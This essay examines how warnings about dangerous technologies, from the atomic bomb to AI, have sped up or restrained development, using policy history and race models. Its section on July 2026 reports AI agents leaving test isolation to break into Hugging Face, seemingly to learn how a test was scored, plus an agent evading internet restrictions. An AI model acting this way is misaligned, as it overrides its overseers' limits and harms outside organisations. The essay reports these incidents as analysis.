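Warnings about the hazards of AI had more effect on governments in 2023. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. In November Britain and 27 other countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, and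 Britain opened the first state institute for testing advanced models. Officials learned more about the models but did not forbid or delay any. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

The best-known rival warning came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety team that spring. His essay *Situational Awareness* extrapolated from the growth in computing power behind the largest models, about threefold a year, and from better methods, which added a similar gain. Together these multiplied effective computing power by about ten a year, or 10,000 over four years, and he thought this could plausibly produce AI able to replace AI researchers by 2027. Automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year. He argued that the first country to reach this point would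 have a decisive military advantage, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He expected the American government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028.

Like Frisch in 1940, Aschenbrenner reasoned mainly from what the technology would allow, without reports of an actual Chinese crash programme. His essay reached influential readers, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it in September 2024. He also started an investment fund that held more than a billion dollars within about a year. But the surge in AI spending had already begun. In March 2024, three months before the essay, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data centre called Stargate. In January 2025, Donald Trump announced a $500 billion project of the same name, to be funded by private investors.

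In November 2024 the first of 32 recommendations from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission gave little evidence of a race. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but the commission was describing important new technologies in general, with each country ahead in some, and not estimating how close China was to AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries which first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, which would be a reason to want AGI first whatever China was doing. Congress did not fund the programme.

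*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argued against an American race to build superintelligence first. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reasoned that China would notice a giant data centre in the desert and would have cause to fear it whether or not the Americans kept control of the system. China could corrupt the training, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the site, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese project. The three men expected a standoff, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, and wanted governments to make it stable while keeping advanced chips away from terrorists.

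Their plan works only if each side can see the other's progress and both agree on where the danger begins. A government that guesses wrong might sabotage harmless work, or expect sabotage and hide its own work more carefully. Three months later Wang joined Meta to lead a new laboratory set up to build superintelligence.

The Trump administration described AI development as a race but did not start a crash programme. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, called *Winning the Race*, contained more than 90 measures, such as lighter regulation and quicker permits for data centres. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train AI models, and show results on at least one scientific problem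 within 270 days. The order provided no new money and aimed to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. Apart from the comparison with the Manhattan Project, it has little in common with the commission's proposal.

Warnings about China have had a clearer effect on trade. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in an attempt to slow China's AI development rather than speed up its own.

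### Whether China is racing

There is good evidence that Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has described it as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. Since 2017, the Chinese government has also wanted to make the country the world's leading centre for AI by 2030.

Neither fact shows that the state has a crash programme for superintelligence. The government's main plan of August 2025, "AI Plus", aims to spread AI throughout the economy, with 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Its chip purchases don't suggest a desperate hurry either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on the "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the best American AI chip that China could buy under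 licence. He said China was trying to develop its own chips and was probably many years behind. A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would presumably buy the H200s, but one that expected a long contest might refuse them to protect its own industry. The small number of orders is therefore stronger evidence against a sprint than against rivalry.

Chinese companies are close behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six or seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 if Chinese laboratories could not follow the American ones. Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and read what American researchers publish. When American companies move faster, they therefore speed up Chinese companies too, much as in Bostrom's example of the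 country that cannot keep its secrets. For the same reason, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than people usually assume. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less American progress to learn from.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the commission's. China has strong AI companies and a government that wants them to succeed, but nobody has publicly shown that the state is trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret effort is possible, though the shortage of chips limits its potential size.

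### The break-in of July 2026 and the first pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could hack, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

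The two companies then did what none had done after the letter of 2023. By their own accounts, they held back the following:

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of trial-and-error training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training exercises | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
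| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November |

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" gave supporters of a slowdown a slogan that summer. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared mid-August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The lull had ended by 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

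The incident seems to have persuaded the companies where the letter had not, because the agents that escaped were their own. Continuing now also carried a plausible risk of lawsuits and stolen models, so a company could have paused out of self-interest alone.

### Amodei's essay and Trump's answer

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry govern the speed of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chips. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him about the need to slow down. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps, and thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI later announced some form of embedded evaluators too.

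Trump answered within a day. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he did not want to give up America's edge over China, and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes his view that a smart president was all the protection the country needed. In a call to a technology conference that month, he described the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax" and suggested that China might be among those who wanted to hold back American AI.

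Trump had heard warnings about the dangers of AI and warnings about China, and he acted on the warnings about China. Truman acted similarly in 1950, when he asked only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. Unlike Truman, who ordered a weapon that nobody would otherwise have built that year, Trump only declined to slow down companies that were already developing AI.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped much of its work on its most capable models, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised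 limits in tests. A successor, Astra 6.2, was out by 26 November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The public got a new Astra perhaps a month or two later than OpenAI had planned.

After the Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, Trump softened his tone and said he did not mind guardrails, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He still opposed any rule that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes the warning about China: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

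### Talking to the rival

The American and Chinese governments were talking throughout, and at a summit in Beijing in May they agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said such talks would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable. The atomic scientists had no comparable source of information about Germany.

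In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Officials in Beijing called the dialogue an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The channel might stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. In the same article Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead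 makes it easier for Trump to approve talks. If so, belief in an American lead has helped diplomacy, which fear of a missile gap had hindered.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) in EconoTimes. Xi's request is weak evidence of restraint, because the country that is behind gains most when the country ahead slows down. Three days before the meeting, the American government had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China objected.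 Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against cyberattacks that use Chinese models, which officials in Beijing could easily take as a reason to develop AI faster.

### A six-week delay

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, as a follow-up to the first. This time, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a pace limit for the industry, and speed limits on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors.

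Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of such a lead. American companies would lose less of their lead if Chinese companies depend on American progress as much as ChinaTalk supposes.

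Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. It wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how often companies train such models. If a company trained one every 90 days and could make no progress without the newest one, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait would double the cycle's length.

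Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic loses much by any of this. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, and it released two updated models in November. *Same Song* accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It seems right that the delay is probably real, but the only evidence for its length is Anthropic's word, and it did not interrupt sales.

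Amodei hopes that a careful company near the front will set standards that others copy, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's whole approach, arguing that its race toward superintelligence induces other companies to race too and that the company could set an example from second place. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. His case for slowing down and his case for staying in the race both start from fear of the technology, as Szilard's did in 1939.

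### What the capability data can show

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, so the faster rate has roughly held.

If the old rate would otherwise have continued, the faster growth between April 2024 and September 2026 was worth

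0.9 × 29 months ≈ 26 months

of progress at that rate. This is a rough ceiling on what warnings could have added in that period, and it includes everything else that sped AI up.

The timing doesn't suggest that warnings were the main cause. The change came before Aschenbrenner's essay, the commission's report and the Action Plan. It came a year after the pause letter, but companies need many months to plan and train a model, and ChatGPT's success had already given them a commercial reason to spend more. Around the same time, developers also learned to train models to reason through problems step by step. Progress also prompts warnings, because people write open letters when a new model startles them, so the two would rise together even if the letters had no effect. The rate has been steady since 2024, but warnings could still have had an effect if those about China sped up progress and those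 about danger slowed it.

Another cause of acceleration has recently appeared. METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, probably mainly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. METR's range was from a 30% speedup to a tripling, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. If AI itself now determines the pace of research, a rise in next year's index will be even less informative about warnings.

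It is more useful to ask what the warnings paid for. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown at least fourfold a year. At that rate 10% more of it brings a given level forward by

12 × log 1.1 / log 4 ≈ 0.8 months,

or about 25 days. If fear of China had led the American government to approve data centres so quickly that companies had 10% more computing power, it would have gained less than a month. Even doubling the total would gain only six months. The pauses of 2026 were of about the same size in the other direction. They delayed some models by weeks, though only at the companies that paused.

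### AI compared with the bomb

Private companies pay for most AI, whereas the American government paid for the bomb, spending about 0.4% of national output in the peak year. The Financial Times counted about $410 billion of capital investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2025, or roughly 1.3% of American output, though some of it was unrelated to AI and some was abroad. A letter to a president therefore matters less than it did in 1939, and a warning that persuades investors, like Altman's message to Musk, may matter more.

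Companies fund AI development because they can sell the product. Unlike the atomic bomb, which had no customers, AI would attract money even without a rival or a war. This makes it much harder for a warning to bring AI forward by years, and also harder for a warning to stop it.

In 1942 the Americans did not know how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. Today anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, and estimates usually put them six months to a year behind American models. The competitor certainly exists this time, so Americans are most likely to misjudge what the Chinese government is trying to do or what Chinese laboratories have not released.

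Verification is difficult for both nuclear weapons and AI, in different ways. Uranium plants and hydrogen bomb tests were hard to hide. Large data centres are visible too, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Even a cooperative company limits what inspectors see. Anthropic, for example, did not let METR examine how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, or let it publish Anthropic's assessment of its own progress on fundamental algorithms.

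Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed monitoring progress with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Companies could publish the figure without revealing their methods. But it mostly reflects pretraining, so a company could agree to hold it steady and still make its models more capable in later stages of training.

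The comparison fails most seriously over control. A bomb in storage stays there until somebody moves it, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any order to. Suppose that at a careful pace there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence first, and that an American system would have a 5% chance of escaping control. The chance of one bad outcome or the other is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%.

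If hurrying halves the first risk but raises the second to 20%, the total is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%,

so the country is worse off for having hurried. These figures are invented, and they leave out the chance that a Chinese system would escape as well, which makes losing the race worse. For the atomic bomb the second risk was close to zero. The nearest equivalent was the fear of igniting the atmosphere, which physicists ruled out by calculation. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for superintelligence.

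## The steps by which a warning becomes a programme

A government that hears a warning about a dangerous technology has to compare the risk of building it with the risk of leaving it to a rival. A small decision model shows how one warning can push either way. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real weapon. A state builds if

*p* × *L* > *C* + *h* × *D*,

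where *p* is the chance that a rival builds the weapon, *L* the loss from being second, *C* the cost of building, *h* the chance that building it causes a disaster, and *D* the damage from that disaster.

If *L* and *D* are both 100, *C* is 10, *p* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.05, the left side is 20 and the right side is 10 + 5 = 15, so the state builds. Scientists then issue a hazard warning that persuades the government to raise *h* to 0.15. The right side rises to 25, which would stop the programme if *p* stayed the same. But the rival has heard the warning too and may now take the weapon more seriously. If the government therefore raises *p* to 0.35, the left side becomes 35 and the state still builds. With these numbers, the warning stops the programme only if it raises *p* by five percentage points or less.

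The answer also depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with coming second. If *D* is 300, the right side is 10 + 45 = 55, and the state holds back even when *p* is 0.35. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to pursue superintelligence and includes a separate term for this difference. Without that term, losing control of an AI would count as no worse than submitting to the other country.

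Among other simplifications, the model treats *p* as fixed, but a rival that sees the state building may start too. At *p* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.15, two such states would both hold back, yet each would build if it were sure the other was building, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. The model also assumes a state that builds cannot come second. If building only halves that risk, the gain at *p* = 0.35 is 17.5 instead of 35, which is less than 25.

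The value of *h* isn't fixed either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people and computers away from that research. If haste doubled *h* from 0.15 to 0.30, the right side would be 40, and the state would do better not to race. The model also leaves out accidents in the rival's laboratories, which could hurt both countries, and alternatives such as spying or negotiating. Finally, it represents the state as a single person with honest estimates. In practice many people supply the estimates, and some of them want the programme for other reasons.

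### Learning that a weapon is powerful and possible

People who hear a warning about a technology's hazards learn that it is powerful, and some of them may want that power. The clearest evidence is Zawahiri's message to al-Qaeda's military chief, in which he wrote that the enemy's worries had drawn his attention to biological weapons. But the early warnings about atomic energy from Soddy, Curie and Wells led no government to act, because nobody knew how to begin.

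Governments have responded more to evidence that a weapon is possible. Ord compares the wartime bomb programmes to an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. A government had to decide how much to spend without knowing how much a bomb would cost. If it spent too little, it lost the money and got no bomb.

Suppose that a bomb is worth $5 billion to a government, which could spend $2 billion trying to build one. If it sees a 30% chance that this will be enough, the attempt is worth 0.3 × $5 billion = $1.5 billion, less than it costs. If another country then explodes a bomb, the chance rises to nearly 100% and the attempt is worth almost $5 billion. The government now has good reason to pay for the attempt, even though the bomb is no cheaper or more useful than before. Ord therefore counts the fact that a bomb would work among the most important secrets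 of the war. The Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed that secret.

The comparison with an auction is imperfect because an auction has one winner, whereas the Soviet Union built its own bomb four years after the United States. Whether a government succeeded depended mainly on how hard the bomb was to build, and only partly on what other governments did.

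A warning is also much weaker evidence of feasibility than an explosion, unless it comes with a calculation, as Frisch and Peierls's did. Most governments have never tried to make an atomic bomb, even though they have known since 1945 that it works. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give Argentina and Brazil as examples of countries that have the technical ability but are unwilling to risk a race.

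### Rivals, recruits and institutions

A warning about a rival raises *p* directly. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb is the simplest example, since by one account he asked only whether the Russians could build it. Einstein's two warnings about Germany are evidence against this, because the American government responded with just $6,000.

The difference makes sense if *p* is the chance that the rival tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose an American official in 1940 thought Germany was 80% likely to try for a bomb but, if it tried, only 5% likely to get one during the war, making his *p* 4%. If the British calculations raised the second figure to 50%, *p* would rise to 40% without any new information from Germany. Warnings about a rival therefore most affect officials who already believe that the weapon can be built.

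Fear also brings in able people, and money cannot always replace them. Ord reports that scientific work took only 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget, but that no country could have found many more first-rate scientists during the war. He doubts that the plutonium bomb would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

People who think they are preventing a catastrophe may also accept terms they would otherwise refuse. In 1959 Ellsberg's former adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out by going to RAND for a high salary. According to the memoir quoted in *Are you really in a race?*, Ellsberg replied that he would gladly work there without pay. But fear can also lead able people to oppose a weapon. The biologist Matthew Meselson, alarmed by germ weapons, used his access to Kissinger to argue against them.

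Institutions that already want a programme can use a warning to justify it. The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles fit this pattern, but they don't prove that anyone was dishonest, since people whose job is to imagine attacks from the air may sincerely expect more of them. Even if the estimate is sincere, the official who supplies *p* in the decision model also gains from building. A leader with independent evidence can resist the pressure to build, as Eisenhower did over the bomber gap.

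### Defence, secrecy and momentum

Defenders may copy a weapon to study it, as the CIA did with a Soviet germ bomblet. Another country can then see that defensive study as a warning about a rival. Better encryption is an exception because it protects people without requiring a new weapon.

Secrecy then makes mistakes harder to find. In 1942, when American physicists calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, nobody outside the project reviewed their work. Ord points out that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside scrutiny, and that the physicists had a stake in the answer because they wanted the bomb for their country. He suggests that a separate team should have repeated the analysis and a "red team" should have made the strongest case against going ahead.

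The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but American bomb designers made a serious error in a similar calculation twelve years later. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT, and it released three times as much. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Outsiders had no chance to check this assumption, though they might have missed the error too.

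*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race would encourage secrecy in the same way and make public debate about the risks harder. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If so, secrecy would hide the estimate of *h* from outsiders when they had the most reason to check it.

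Secrecy can also slow the spread of a dangerous technology by leaving a rival's mistakes uncorrected, as it may have done with the German error about graphite.

Once a programme exists, it can continue after its original reason has gone. The Manhattan Project went on after Germany surrendered. Szilard recalled Byrnes arguing that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason for using the bomb, since nobody can recover money already spent.

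A more respectable reason to finish is that less remains to be spent. Once the state in the decision model has spent 8 of its 10 units, it has only 2 left to spend. With *h* at 0.05, it needed *p* above (10 + 5) / 100 = 0.15 to start, but it needs *p* above only (2 + 5) / 100 = 0.07 to finish, so it can sensibly complete a weapon that it would no longer begin. This might excuse Groves for carrying on in early 1944, when a German bomb was unlikely but still possible, but it can't explain what happened after May 1945, when the chance of one was zero.

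Programmes sometimes stop when the fear behind them goes away. In late 1942 the Americans ran their first reactor and began to worry that Germany might have had one for years. If so, the Germans could have stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943 some of the leading atomic scientists were frightened enough to begin theoretical work on a similar weapon. Further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack, and the work ended. The project was presumably easier to abandon than the bomb because it had no factories and only a few people working on it.

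### Whether it helps to know more about a rival

The Americans began working on radioactive poisons because they knew too little about Germany, and stopped when they understood the threat better. Better information might prevent other mistaken races too, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which information can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

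Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume the teams settle into an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone.

When two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01 / 2 = 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it would now run a 1% risk of disaster, a loss of 0.005. The two effects cancel, so the team gains nothing by lowering its safety.

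If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take greater risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, and the overall chance of disaster is 33%.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win with any safety level below 0.2, and would rather have even a small chance of success than lose. The leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3 before its rival gives up. A closer race is more dangerous, and the overall chance of disaster is 42%.

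The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the precipice* to this case and three others.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

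Lower enmity makes the race safer, and here more teams make it more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more companies similarly shifts its resources toward speed.

The claim that ignorance is safest depends on teams not knowing their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now test their models constantly, so the last two columns are more relevant, and there more information can make the race either safer or more dangerous. When enmity is moderate and capability matters less, as in the third row, publishing every team's capability makes the race safer.

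Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model luck also matters, and it matters less as a number they call *decisiveness* rises. With a lead of 0.5, a team wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and over 99% of the time if it is 10. When luck plays a large part, a team gains little by cutting safety. States take more risks when they learn they are close and compete less when they learn they are far apart. In the model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they illustrate, private information becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6.

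They illustrate both effects with historical examples. Sputnik showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, built six bombs by 1990 and did not set off a race with its rivals. But these are examples of haste and secrecy, while the model is about precautions. A country can work faster or acquire more missiles without taking fewer precautions.

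A wide gap between competitors can be more dangerous than a close race. The earlier paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, models a race in which a wide gap lowers the risk between mild competitors but raises it between bitter enemies. A state that is far behind and dreads its rival's victory has little to lose by taking risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that players' positions in a race affected how much risk they took. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the risks in the game fell only on the players who took them.

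Ord offers the radioactive poison episode as a counterexample to *Racing to the precipice*, because in that case ignorance of the rival started the dangerous work. He doesn't conclude that information always helps. If the Germans had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, they would very likely have expanded their programme instead of giving up on a bomb. News about a rival usually speeds a race up if the rival is close and slows it down if the rival is far behind.

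Knowing whether a rival has stopped may matter more than knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if their competitors paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Their model has two companies that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Each advance raises profits but may cause a disaster that ruins both. If another month of work would raise a company's future profits by 3% with a 2% risk of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. Later the risk exceeds the gain, and each company would rather stop, provided the other does too.

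If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends by that point, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each finds out only after a delay, a company that stops alone gives up profits while its rival keeps running the risk. It is then possible that neither will ever stop, in which case disaster is eventually certain.

Faster detection does not always help, even here. Suppose each company thinks the other might be reckless enough never to stop. If trust is very low, both race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

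*Racing to the precipice* and *Racing to Ruin* can therefore both be right. Publishing test scores could make two AI companies less careful by showing them that they are nearly level, while proof that one had stopped training could help the other stop. That proof is hard to get. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that outsiders see an AI company's progress only after a delay, when it releases a model. A company that stopped training today could keep releasing finished models for months, and its rivals could not tell that it had stopped.

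## Why some warnings led to restraint

Companies and governments struggle to stop dangerous work when they can't tell whether their rivals have stopped. Yet when a committee of American biologists asked scientists around the world to halt certain experiments in July 1974, every laboratory complied, as far as anyone knows.

### A pause in genetic engineering

The experiments used *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a telephone call in June 1971 in which the microbiologist Robert Pollack objected to the plan. Berg consulted colleagues and dropped it. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made it easy to combine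 DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and Berg chaired the committee that called for the pause.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. On the evening before the vote, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation, which made them more determined to agree on something. They voted to resume work with precautions that depended on the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They also ruled out a few kinds of experiment. Four or five people voted against, among them James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause. The next day NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories.

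The pause lasted about seven months. By Fredrickson's account, the rules were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that the rules placed few limits on research by 2015, and that the dangers the scientists had feared were "close to non-existent". It is still disputed whether the scientists should have known this in 1975.

Grace also doubts that the rules would have been enough if the dangers had been real and extreme. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month and better precautions halve the rate. That would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it would only delay the destruction by about a month.

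The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda, on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with them. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) points out that the Soviet Union sent three scientists to the conference while planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. Scientists at Asilomar could restrain their own profession but had no influence over a secret military programme.

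### Fallout and blinding lasers

Nuclear powers agreed to limit testing after people had been hurt. The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 dropped radioactive ash on inhabited Pacific islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that collects in bones. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

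The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, but the Soviets resumed in September 1961. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Distant instruments could detect debris from an explosion in the air, but they could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept no more than three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

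The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty limited fallout more than it limited weapons development. President Kennedy won over his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign the treaty, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

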